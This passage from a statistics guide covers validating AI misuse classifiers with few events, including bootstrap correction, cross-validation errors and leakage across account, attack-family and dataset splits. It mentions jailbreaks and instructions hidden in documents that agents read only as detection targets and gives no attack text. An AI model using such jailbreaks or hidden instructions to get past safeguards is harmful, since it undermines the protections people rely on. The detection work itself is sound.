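The previous section used the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for a finished classifier. Optimism correction also resamples the data, but it trains a new model on every resample. The steps are:

1. Train the classifier on all the data and measure its performance on the same data. This is the apparent performance, $\theta_{\text{app}}$.
2. Draw a resample of the same size from the data, with replacement. If events come in clusters, draw whole accounts.
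3. Train a model on the resample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any choice of inputs or settings.
4. Measure this model's performance on its own resample, $\theta_{b,\text{boot}}$, and on the original data, $\theta_{b,\text{orig}}$. The difference is one estimate of optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

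With $B$ resamples, the corrected performance is

$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{app}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\theta_{b,\text{boot}} - \theta_{b,\text{orig}}\right).$$

Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 bootstrap resamples. Like cross-validation, the bootstrap evaluates a training procedure, and the models trained on the resamples are not deployed.

Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, give an example where the correction works. They predicted death within 30 days in 2,188 heart attack patients, 6.2% of whom died. A logistic regression with 8 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. After correction, the AUCs were 0.810 and 0.811, so almost all of the apparent gain from the nine extra predictors was optimism.

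The bootstrap treats the original data as the whole population and each resample as a training set drawn from it. The chance that a given item is missing from a resample of size $n$ is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 36.8%, so each model is trained on about 63.2% of the items it is later tested on.

A logistic regression with a handful of predictors can't memorise individual patients, so the overlap does little harm. The drop in its performance from the resample to the original data is then a good estimate of the drop from the original data to new patients. For a model that can memorise, the estimated drop can be much too small. Suppose a classifier always flags the events it trained on but only 80% of new ones. Its apparent recall is 100%. Each resampled model flags all of the 63.2% of events it was trained on and 80% of the rest, for a recall of 92.6%. The estimated optimism is therefore 7.4 percentage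 points instead of 20, and the corrected recall is 92.6% instead of 80%.

Two variants give more weight to the items missing from each resample. If $\theta_{\text{out}}$ is the average performance on those items, the .632 estimator is

$$\theta_{.632} = 0.368\,\theta_{\text{app}} + 0.632\,\theta_{\text{out}}.$$

The .632+ estimator replaces the fixed weight 0.632 with one that grows as the overfitting gets worse:

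$$w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368R}, \qquad R = \frac{\theta_{\text{out}} - \theta_{\text{app}}}{\gamma - \theta_{\text{app}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the performance of a model that has learned nothing, which is 0.5 for the AUC. When the model learns nothing that carries over to new data, $R$ is 1 and so is $w$, and only the left-out items count. For the memorising classifier, $\gamma$ is close to zero, because a useless classifier with a low flag rate would catch almost no events. The .632 estimate of recall is then 87.4% and the .632+ estimate is 86.4%. Both are closer to 80% than the ordinary correction but still too high, since both include the apparent performance.

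### A comparison on 9.6 million visits

Coley and colleagues compared the three designs on a rare event, suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, and checked their estimates against later data. The dataset had 9,610,318 visits from seven health systems, and suicide followed 2,318 of them. The number of people who died was smaller, because one death could follow several visits. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used over a hundred predictors, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier suicide attempts.

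They trained one forest on all visits from a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half. They trained a second forest on all the patients and evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation and by bootstrap optimism correction with 500 resamples. Each resample drew patients rather than individual visits and kept the proportion of patients who died by suicide fixed. Both forests then made predictions for 3,754,137 later visits, 710 of them followed by suicide.

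| Training data and internal method | Internal AUC (95% interval) | AUC on later visits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients, held-out test | 0.846 (0.817–0.870) | 0.814 (0.771–0.851) |
| All patients, five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 (0.812–0.851) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |
| All patients, bootstrap correction | 0.878 (0.861–0.890) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |

Cross-validation was closest to the later result and the bootstrap was furthest. Changes in patients or care between the two periods could explain part of the gap between any internal figure and the later one, but not the difference between the bootstrap's 0.878 and cross-validation's 0.832, because both are estimates for the same training procedure on the same visits.

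The bootstrap also overestimated recall. Coley and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk scores in the training data, so about a tenth of visits counted as high-risk. For the forest trained on all patients, recall was 50.5% by cross-validation, 63.2% by the bootstrap and 53.0% on later visits. For the other forest, it was 54.0% on the held-out test set and 52.0% on later visits. A team that compared the bootstrap AUC of 0.878 with the held-out AUC of 0.846 would have wrongly concluded that training on all patients produced a better model, since the two forests performed equally well on later visits.

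Splitting therefore did not visibly harm the model, probably because half the patients still supplied over a thousand events. But it made the estimate less precise: the held-out interval for the AUC was 36% wider than the cross-validated one, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of events. Coley and colleagues calculated the cross-validated interval by resampling finished predictions without refitting any models, so it may be too narrow for the reason Bates and colleagues give. This problem is probably much milder with millions of visits than with 90 observations, but the true difference in width may still be somewhat less than 36%.

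Coley and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's failure to the 63.2% overlap. They add that a forest can fit more complex patterns as the dataset grows, while a logistic regression with a fixed set of predictors can't. They expect the .632 and .632+ estimators to have the same weakness. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their study differed from earlier ones in the type of model, the number of predictors, the size of the dataset and the rarity of the event, and they say they can't tell which difference was responsible. They used one dataset and one kind of model, and leave neural networks to future work.

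*Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model* (Liao, 2020) reports an earlier version of the analysis that supports the overlap account. The apparent AUC was 0.926, and the bootstrap correction lowered it only to 0.911. Cross-validation gave 0.832, as in the later paper. The correction therefore removed about a sixth of the gap between the apparent and cross-validated AUC.

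The thesis seems to have resampled visits instead of people, which may be why its corrected AUC was even higher than the paper's 0.878. A resample that lacks one of a patient's visits will often contain others, so the model has already been trained on that patient when it is tested on the missing visit. The choice also affected the confidence intervals. For the same AUC of 0.811 on later visits, the paper's interval (0.768–0.849) was nearly three times as wide as the thesis's (0.795–0.824).

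Every internal method also overstated precision, because suicide became rarer between the two periods. At the 90th percentile, the cross-validated precision in Liao's thesis was 120 suicides per 100,000 flagged visits, but precision in the later period was 91 per 100,000.

### The case for the bootstrap

The main evidence for the bootstrap comes from Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*. From data on 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, they drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients. They fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors to each sample and measured its actual performance on the remaining patients. The samples contained between 40 and 640 deaths, or 5 to 80 events per variable (deaths divided by predictors). Split-sample estimates were too pessimistic and varied widely. Ten-fold cross-validation had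 little bias or variation but didn't suit every performance measure. They recommended the bootstrap, which gave stable and nearly unbiased estimates.

For regression models, Austin and Steyerberg (2017) also prefer the bootstrap to splitting the data, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*. Collins and colleagues share this preference. In their trauma data, bootstrap estimates came closer than split-sample estimates to the performance in the full trial. Collins and colleagues add that cross-validation often does about as well as the bootstrap.

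Iba and colleagues examined the conditions more closely in 80 simulated scenarios based on heart attack data. They varied the number of predictors (8 or 17), the events per variable (3 to 40) and the share of patients with the event (6.25% to 50%), and compared each estimate with the AUC on 500,000 new simulated patients. With at least 10 events per variable, the ordinary correction and the .632 and .632+ estimators all worked well. With 3 to 5 events per variable and half the patients having the event, the ordinary correction and the .632 estimator were too high by up to 0.04. The .632+ estimator had less bias but was sometimes more variable, so its total error was often no smaller. When only 6.25% of patients had the event, the biases were at most about 0.02, but those scenarios had larger samples because it takes more patients to reach the same number of events.

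A simulation of rare events also favours the bootstrap, but its comparison has a flaw. Mondol and Rahman (2017), in *A Comparison of Internal Validation Methods for Validating Predictive Models*, generated datasets of 300 people with five predictors and about 15, 25 or 50 events. They found that the bootstrap and its variants had the least bias, while split samples and ten-fold cross-validation underestimated performance. However, they measured bias against the AUC of the true model, which has the exact coefficients used to generate the data. A model fitted to 15 events will usually perform worse than that, so a method that estimated its performance correctly would seem too pessimistic, and an optimistic method would seem accurate. Part of their result may still be real, as they suggest, because ten-fold cross-validation divides those 15 events among ten groups, leaving some with only one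 or none.

The bootstrap overestimates performance when predictors far outnumber events. In *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025) simulated cancer patients with four clinical variables and the activity levels of 15,000 genes, 200 of which affected relapse. They used penalised regression, which shrinks the weights of the predictors towards zero to limit overfitting. With 100 patients, the models had an AUC of 0.50 on independent data, no better than chance. For the version that drops most predictors, five-fold cross-validation gave 0.52 and a held-out test 0.50, but the bootstrap gave 0.82. With 1,000 patients, the independent AUC was 0.60. Cross-validation gave 0.61, a held-out test 0.58, the .632+ estimator 0.56 and the bootstrap 0.73.

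Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues describe a simpler bootstrap than the one above. It averages the performance of the resampled models on the original data and doesn't subtract anything from the apparent performance, so their result isn't a direct test of the standard correction. But for the suicide forest, Liao got 0.920 with the simpler version and 0.911 with the standard one, so the subtraction wouldn't necessarily have helped much. The held-out tests were right on average but varied widely. With 50 patients, their AUC had a standard deviation of 0.17 across simulations, so a useless model could easily score 0.7.

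These findings are compatible because the bootstrap works for regressions with a few predictors and roughly ten or more events for each, but can fail badly for models flexible enough to memorise their training data. In Liao's suicide study, the apparent AUC was more than 0.1 too high even with 9.6 million visits. This limits the claim by Collins and colleagues that researchers with very large datasets can simply report the apparent performance because little optimism remains. Whether a dataset is large enough depends on the number of events and the flexibility of the model, so the number of rows can be a poor guide.

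### Matching the design to the classifier

The table below compares the designs for 120 events from 40 accounts. The fourth column uses the design effect of 2 assumed earlier, and the last column includes the final model.

| Design | Events used to train each tested model | Events scored | Equivalent independent events | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, test only | none | 120 | 60 | 0 |
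| 50% split | 60 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| 80/20 split | 96 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 96 | 120 | 60 | 6 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 108 | 120 | 60 | 11 |
| Bootstrap correction, 500 resamples | about 76 different ones | 120, most already seen | unclear | 501 |

A company that buys a classifier, downloads a guard model such as Llama Guard 4, or gives a general-purpose model a fixed prompt has nothing to train. It can use all 120 events for testing, and it doesn't need cross-validation or optimism correction because there is no training procedure to repeat. It can still resample accounts to get a confidence interval. The test is valid only if the classifier stays frozen. Rewriting the prompt after reading the misses, or moving the threshold to catch more of the 120 events, would be tuning on the test data.

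Some classifiers have very few parameters. A team might, for example, use logistic regression to combine the scores of three existing detectors. With 120 events, this model has 40 events per variable, or 20 if the team counts only independent events. That is well within the range where the bootstrap has worked, and refitting the model 500 times takes very little time. Coley and colleagues recommend checking the bootstrap against a method that tests on unseen data, and cross-validation does this with very little extra computing time. If the two estimates differ by more than a point or two, the cross-validated one is safer.

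The developers can also refit a probe quickly, usually in minutes or less, by training it on stored activations. But a probe may have several thousand inputs, so it is much more like the gene models than like a regression with eight predictors. With 4,000 inputs, 120 events give 0.03 events per variable. Cross-validation by account is the best choice here, preferably repeated with several random divisions. The developers can then train the final probe on all 120 events and report the cross-validated result as an estimate for the training procedure. They should treat the width of the interval as a minimum. If the independent-events formula gives a margin of 8 percentage points around a recall of 90%, the correction factor of 1.6 from the simulation by Bates and colleagues would increase it to about 13.

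Fine-tuning a large language model can take hours or days on expensive hardware, and five-fold cross-validation requires six training runs, one for each fold and one for the final model. If the developers also compare ten settings inside every fold, they need more than fifty runs. Collins and colleagues make an exception to their advice against splitting the data when a model is too complex to refit many times, provided both parts are very large.

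The running example doesn't meet that condition. After a 50% split, the model trains on about 60 events from 20 accounts and is tested on the other 60, which are equivalent to 30 independent events. If the measured recall is 90%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 8 if all 120 events were in the test set. With an 80/20 split, the model trains on 96 events, but the test set has the equivalent of only 12 independent events, too few to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 75%.

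The developers can avoid this loss in two ways. They can fine-tune a smaller model, for which five or six runs may be feasible, and cross-validate it. They can also train only on synthetic and red-team misuse and keep all 120 real events for the test. The classifier then doesn't depend on the real events, and the test is more demanding because the training and test events come from different sources. Recall may be lower if the synthetic events differ much from real misuse, but the test will measure that drop, and a classifier trained on only 60 real events may do no better.

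## Errors inside cross-validation when positives are few

Cross-validation can give a wrong result even when developers keep each account in a single fold (one of the parts they split the data into). Most of the errors come from steps that software automates, such as assigning items to folds and combining the results. These errors matter little when every fold has hundreds of events, but with 20 events they can change the reported performance by ten points or more.

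### Folds with few or no events

Suppose a team has 20 independent events and assigns items to ten folds at random. Each fold gets two events on average, but any given fold has a 12% chance of getting none ($0.9^{20}$), and there is a 79% chance that at least one fold gets none. Recall and AUC are undefined for a fold without events. Forman and Scholz report in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that some software then fails, while other software silently skips the fold or records a zero. Recording a zero is the most harmful, since a classifier that catches 80% of the events in each of the other nine folds would have its average recall lowered to 72%.

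Skipping folds that have no events is safer, and Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) did this in their simulations for *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. But the average over the remaining folds still weights events unequally, since an event alone in its fold counts five times as much as one that shares its fold with four others. For recall, the team can avoid both problems by counting the flagged events across all folds and dividing by the 20 events in total.

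The usual way to prevent empty folds is stratification, which divides the events and the benign items among the folds separately. Each fold then has exactly two events, so its recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single fold's result means very little. If true recall is 80%, 4% of folds will miss both events by chance.

Using five folds instead of ten gives each fold four events, and each model trains on 16 events instead of 18. Even without stratification, the chance that any fold has no events is only about 6%. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that the number of folds should never exceed the number of events, because some folds would then have none.

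Repeating cross-validation with new random splits, which Collins and colleagues suggest, doesn't make up for a shortage of events. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, repeated cross-validation ten times on simulated datasets of 50 items. The standard deviation of the AUC fell only moderately, because most of the variation came from which items were in the dataset.

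Stratification is harder when events come in clusters, because each account has to stay in one fold. A simple method is to take the accounts in order from most events to fewest and put each one in the fold with the fewest events so far. This works well if the 120 events in the running example are spread fairly evenly over the 40 accounts. If one account produced 81 of them, one fold has at least 81 events, and the model tested on that fold trains on at most 39. No division of the accounts can fix this, so the developers would do better to limit how many events they take from each account.

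Forman and Scholz add that stratification may be impossible when an item can belong to several classes. If a classifier has separate outputs for malware, fraud and weapons, its folds may be balanced for misuse as a whole while some contain no weapons events. The team should count events per fold for every category it reports.

### Pooling scores or averaging folds

The average of the fold AUCs can differ widely from an AUC calculated on the pooled scores, because pooling compares scores from different models, which may use different scales. Suppose two folds have two events and two benign items each:

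| | Event scores | Benign scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold A | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Fold B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

Both models rank every event above every benign item in their own fold. After pooling, the two events from fold B score below the two benign items from fold A, so 4 of the 16 event-benign pairs are in the wrong order. A single threshold has the same problem, since at 0.65 the model for fold A catches both of its events and the model for fold B catches neither.

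In practice, the AUC computed on pooled scores can be much lower than the average AUC across folds. Forman and Scholz trained a text classifier on a dataset with 38 positive cases, 2.5% of the items. The AUCs in four stratified folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. The score curves of two folds lined up, but the other two were shifted a long way, which lowered the pooled AUC.

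The average is the better estimate for a company that will deploy one frozen classifier, because the company will never compare scores from two different models. The pooled figure matters to a company that retrains its classifier every month but keeps the old threshold, because a shift in scores would then change how much misuse the system catches.

Montoya Perez and colleagues note that averaging can give estimates that vary a lot in small datasets. This is probably a minor concern for misuse classifiers. With 200,000 benign items in ten folds, averaging compares each event with 20,000 of them instead of all 200,000, which loses very little information. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of events, and pooling doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

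### Stratification bias

Pooling can also bias the AUC downward. If a fold contains more events than average, the data left for training contain fewer. Many classifiers give lower scores when events are rarer in their training data, so the model tested on the event-rich fold gives lower scores to every case in it. After pooling, events therefore tend to rank too low. Parker and colleagues call this stratification bias. In their simulations with ten-fold cross-validation, the pooled AUC could be below 0.3 on random data, where the correct value is 0.5.

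The bias is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, where every item is its own fold. Suppose a dataset has 20 events and 80 benign items, and a model ignores its inputs and always predicts the share of events in its training data. It gives each left-out event a score of 19/99 (0.192) and each left-out benign item a score of 20/99 (0.202). Every event scores below every benign item, so the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

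The error can also inflate the AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues describe an equally useless model whose constant score is 1 divided by the number of events in the training data, minus 1 divided by the number of benign items there. In the same dataset, left-out events score 0.040 and left-out benign items score 0.037, so the AUC is 1.

Averaging by fold removes the bias, because every item in a fold gets its score from the same model. Stratification removes most of it, but some remains when the events don't divide evenly among the folds. With 25 events in ten folds, some models train on 22 events and others on 23. Parker and colleagues propose deleting one random event from each of the larger training sets, and doing the same for benign items, so that all models train on the same mix.

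For a good misuse classifier, stratification bias is probably much smaller than in these examples. Suppose one fold contains 5 of the 20 events and another contains none. The models tested on them then train on 15 and 20 events, and this difference shifts the scores by $\ln(20/15)$, or 0.29, in log-odds. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread and the AUC is 0.95, the average event and the average benign item differ by about 5.4 in log-odds, so a shift of 0.29 reorders few pairs. Parker and colleagues likewise found that the bias shrank as the classes became easier to separate. The shifted scales that Forman and Scholz observed are a greater concern because they occurred even with stratified folds.

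Developers can test for these errors by shuffling the labels. They assign the misuse labels to random accounts, run the whole procedure again and calculate the AUC, which should be 0.5 on average. With 20 independent events, a single shuffle could easily give 0.4 or 0.6 by chance, but the average of 50 shuffles should fall within about 0.02 of 0.5. If it doesn't, the procedure is biased. This test can also detect leaks, such as using the test labels to choose the classifier's inputs.

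### Leave-pair-out cross-validation

Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, propose another way to avoid comparing different models. The developers hold out one event and one benign item, train a model on everything else, and check whether the event scores higher. They repeat this for every possible pair. If $f_{-ij}$ is the model trained without event $i$ and benign item $j$, the estimate is

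$$\widehat{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} H\big(f_{-ij}(i) - f_{-ij}(j)\big),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of events and benign items, and $H$ is 1 for a positive difference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a negative one. In the simulations by Airola and colleagues, the estimate was almost unbiased and varied as little as the best alternatives.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation requires too much computation for most misuse classifiers. With 20 events and 200,000 benign items, developers would have to train 4 million models, one for each pair of an event and a benign item. For some simple models, such as least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights, a shortcut from Airola and colleagues avoids most of this computation. When exchanges are clustered by account, developers would also have to leave out all other exchanges from the two accounts in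 each pair.

The method also doesn't rank all the items, so developers can't use it to draw an ROC curve or find recall at a low false positive rate. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by holding out every pair of items, including pairs from the same class, and treating each comparison as a match in a tournament. An item's score is its number of wins. This requires training even more models, so it is only practical for small datasets.

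### Precision and F1

Precision and the F1 score need a different approach from the AUC. The table shows a four-fold example from Forman and Scholz, with 15 events among 1,504 items.

| Fold | Events | Events flagged | Benign items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
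| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| All items together | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 58% |

The average of the four folds' F1 scores is 69%. Averaging precision and recall first, then calculating F1 from the two averages, gives 73%. Calculating F1 from the counts summed across the folds gives 58%. Precision averaged across the folds is similarly misleading at 60%, when only 14 of the 33 flagged items (42%) were events. The first fold raises that average a great deal, although it contributed only three flags.

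Forman and Scholz compared these methods by simulating ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 items, using a classifier with a known F1 score. Computing F1 from the counts added up across folds was the only method that was almost unbiased, and the errors of the other methods grew as events became rarer. When the classifier flags nothing in a fold, precision is undefined, and software has to record a zero or skip the fold. In another of their examples, the classifier missed all four events in one fold. The total counts gave an F1 of 77%. The average F1 across folds was 67% when that fold was recorded as zero and 89% when it was skipped, because skipping it left out the classifier's worst result.

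Developers should therefore add up the counts across folds before computing recall, precision, F1 and the false positive rate, but compute the AUC in each fold and average the results. They should also say which method they used, because software packages differ. When Forman and Scholz wrote, two parts of WEKA, a popular package, used different methods by default.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

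Developers often use the same folds to compare settings and then report the result of the winner. This result is too high, because the winner usually had some luck. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true recall of 80%, and the developers test each on 30 events. If their errors are independent, the best one will have a measured recall of about 92% on average. With 1,000 events, it will be about 82%. A useful approximation for the best of 20 is

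$$p + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true recall and $n$ is the number of events. It gives 94% for 30 events, slightly too high because the normal approximation is rough for so few.

Real candidates tend to miss the same difficult events, which reduces the inflation. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the approximation would give about 90% instead of 94%. Some candidates are also truly better than others, so part of the winner's lead may be real. But the developers can't determine how much of the lead is real using the same events they used to choose the winner.

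Random seeds count as candidates too. If a team trains a classifier under five settings with four seeds each and reports the best result, it has chosen among 20 candidates, even if the report mentions only one setting.

Choosing a threshold using the test events causes a similar error. If developers lower the threshold until the classifier catches 18 of 20 events, measured recall is 90% by construction. If the events are independent, expected recall on new ones is 18/21, or 86%, whatever the distribution of the scores. True recall at this threshold also has about a 1 in 11 chance of being below 75%. If the threshold is instead set to catch 108 of 120 independent events, expected recall is 108/121, or 89%, so the bias nearly disappears.

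Developers can often avoid this error without giving up any events, because benign traffic is plentiful. They can set aside, say, 50,000 benign exchanges and choose each model's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of them, which keeps the test events out of the choice of threshold. This also deals with the shifted scales in the pooling example, since each model gets a threshold on its own scale.

### Nested cross-validation

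When developers need to tune a classifier and have no separate data for it, they can put the tuning inside cross-validation. Nested cross-validation has an outer loop for testing and an inner loop for choosing the settings:

1. Hold out one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to compare the candidates.
3. Train the winning candidate on all the data outside the held-out fold.
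4. Score the held-out fold once.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the results.

The selected candidate may differ between outer folds, which is fine because the result estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the selection step. To get the classifier they will deploy, the developers run steps 2 and 3 once on all the data.

Every decision that depends on the labels belongs inside the cross-validation loops. Parker and colleagues cite earlier studies of gene data in which researchers used the entire dataset to select the most informative genes before cross-validating. The results were too good because the test items had influenced the selection. Developers of a probe would make the same mistake if they used all the events to choose which layer of the language model to read. Parker and colleagues also cite a 2006 simulation in which Varma and Simon found a similar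 bias when researchers reported the best error rate from the data they had used for tuning.

Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues tuned only the strength of the penalty on large weights in their models of simulated cancer data. Their results suggest how large the effect can be when there is little to tune. With 50 patients, the models were no better than chance on independent data. For the two penalties that drop some predictors, ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57, while nested cross-validation gave 0.48 and 0.50. With 1,000 patients, the nested estimate was slightly higher than the ordinary one (0.63 against 0.61), so tuning may not explain the whole difference in the small samples.

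Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues consider ordinary cross-validation more stable than nested cross-validation, but their figures don't clearly support this. With 50 to 100 patients and the same two penalties, the AUC from nested cross-validation had an equal or smaller standard deviation in every case.

With 20 candidate settings and five folds in each loop, the procedure takes 505 training runs, plus 101 to choose and train the final model. This is feasible for a probe but not for most fine-tuned language models. Their developers can instead choose settings using synthetic misuse or reuse those of an earlier classifier.

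Nested cross-validation gives a less biased estimate of performance, but it doesn't help developers choose a better model. With 20 events and five folds in each loop, the inner loop has 16 events, or three or four per fold. Choosing among 20 candidate models with so few events is close to random. It is probably better to compare two or three substantially different candidates and to choose by AUC, which uses more of the information in the scores than recall at one threshold does.

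### Confidence intervals

A common estimate of the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the fold results divided by the square root of the number of folds. It leaves out the correlation between errors in different folds.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out the effect. Suppose $n$ events are divided equally into folds of $m$, and each event is recorded as caught or missed. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one such result, $\omega$ the covariance between two events in the same fold, and $\gamma$ the covariance between two events in different folds. The variance of cross-validated recall is

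$$\theta = \frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega + (n-m)\,\gamma}{n}.$$

The usual calculation from the spread across folds estimates, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega - m\gamma}{n} = \theta - \gamma.$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, the estimated variance is too small by exactly $\gamma$. Even a tiny covariance matters, because it applies to almost every pair of events. For example, with a recall of 90%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09. If there are 120 events in five folds, and $\omega$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.001 (a correlation of about 1%), the true standard error is 4.2 percentage points, but the estimate from the spread across folds is 2.7.

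If the developers knew $\gamma$, they could correct for it, but one run of cross-validation gives only one value of the overall average. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that, for this reason, no formula can estimate the variance without bias for every kind of data. Repeating the procedure with new divisions doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same events. Developers who run five-fold cross-validation ten times and treat the results as 50 independent measurements will get an interval that is far too narrow.

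How much $\gamma$ matters depends on the model and the data. Bengio and Grandvalet fitted linear regressions with 30 inputs and found that $\gamma$ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. In large samples its contribution was minor unless the data contained outliers, in which case it mattered about as much as $\sigma^2$, even with up to 20 observations per input. If a classifier changes a lot when a few training items change, its interval is therefore likely to be too narrow.

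Software such as the R package cvAUC uses formulas designed for the cross-validated AUC to compute confidence intervals without training extra models. Minus and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data about suicide attempts. The 95% intervals contained the true AUC about 95% of the time only once there were around 1,000 events. With fewer events, they contained it less often, so a team with 20 or 120 events has little assurance that its intervals are accurate.

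Developers can apply the cluster bootstrap to the held-out scores, recalculate recall or the fold-averaged AUC for each resample, and treat the width of the resulting interval as a minimum. To include the variation from retraining, they would have to rerun cross-validation on every resample. A resample can contain the same account several times, and all copies have to go into the same fold, or the model will train on the events it is tested on.

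When comparing two classifiers, developers should use the same folds for both and analyse the difference on each event. This removes the variation from using different divisions. The differences are still correlated across folds, so an ordinary significance test on the fold results can produce a significant result for two equally good classifiers.

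## Splitting by source, attack family and time

A classifier can pass a correctly run cross-validation and still do badly in deployment. A random split gives a good estimate of performance on new items from the same collection. But misuse collections contain many related items, such as copies, rewordings, prompts built from one template, and thousands of texts in the style of a single research dataset. If related items end up in both the training and test sets, the result partly reflects how well the classifier recognises its training material.

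### Related items on both sides

The 120 events in the running example come from 40 accounts, three from each. If developers randomly assign 80% of the exchanges to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test events will have at least one exchange from the same account in the training data. Splitting by account prevents this, but the training and test data can still share jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). In the earlier case, where 40 users copied five jailbreaks, with eight users for each, practically every test event would use a jailbreak that is also in the training data.

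Research datasets often contain groups of related examples by design. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful. Its data contain answers from 16 models to every question, so the same question appears up to 16 times for each attack technique. With a random split, a classifier could learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers and score well without judging the answers. The study therefore keeps all answers to a question in one fold, while balancing the share of harmful answers across folds.

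Leakage can occur even if no text appears twice. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests probes that detect false statements by language models, using questions about scientists, with several per scientist. A random split puts questions about the same person in both the training and test sets. One kind of probe scored higher with a random split than when all questions about a person stayed together. The random version also used a single test set instead of cross-validation, which may explain part of the difference.

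Texts are easy to group by account name or question number, but copied text may have no such label. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, finds near-duplicates by comparing the five-character sequences in each pair of texts. It groups two texts if they share at least 80% of all the sequences that appear in either one. If A is grouped with B and B with C, all three go in the same fold. The F1 score from ordinary folds minus the F1 score from grouped folds is then an estimate of the leakage. If the data contain no near-duplicates by this definition, the two kinds of fold are the same, so a difference of zero gives no information about leakage.

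Text overlap also misses prompts that express the same idea in different words. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, keeps each prompt and its five dialect versions on the same side of the split. The highest remaining text overlap it finds between the two sides is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a single pair. This is good evidence that no prompt was copied across the split, but weaker evidence that none was paraphrased. Developers who write or generate variants should record the original of each one, because they may not be able to work it out later.

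### What each split is evidence for

| Split | What stays together | What the result is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | More exchanges from the same users, methods and sources |
| By account | All exchanges from one user | New users with familiar methods |
| By attack family | All misuse that shares a template, method or author | Methods absent from the training data |
| By dataset | Everything from one source | Material that someone else collected and labelled |
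| By date | Everything after a cutoff | The next period, if traffic keeps changing at a similar rate |

The strictest split isn't always the most realistic. Most misuse next month may well use methods that are already common. If $q$ is the share of future misuse that uses new methods, the recall to expect is

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{known}} + q\,R_{\text{new}},$$

where a split by account estimates $R_{\text{known}}$ and a split by attack family estimates $R_{\text{new}}$. With a recall of 92% on known methods and 60% on new ones, overall recall is about 86% if a fifth of misuse is new and 76% if half is. Few developers know $q$, so it is better to report both figures than to choose one.

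Larger groups also leave fewer independent tests. If all the misuse comes from five jailbreaks, holding out one at a time gives only five results, and recall could be 95% on four of them and 10% on the fifth. The average of 78% would be a poor guide to recall on a sixth jailbreak. Developers should report recall for each family and the number of families, since the effective number of events may be close to five.

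### Leave-one-dataset-out

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of splitting by dataset. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and instructions hidden in emails or other documents that an AI agent reads. The classifiers were linear probes, in this case logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

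In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the developer trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with 17 datasets, after merging two that were very similar. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on held-out test data, but 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier therefore ranked the benign example above the malicious one in 8.8% of malicious-benign pairs, 22 times the 0.4% in cross-validation.

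The held-out test data gave no warning because they came from the official test sets of six datasets that were also in the training data. The drop also occurred with three other models:

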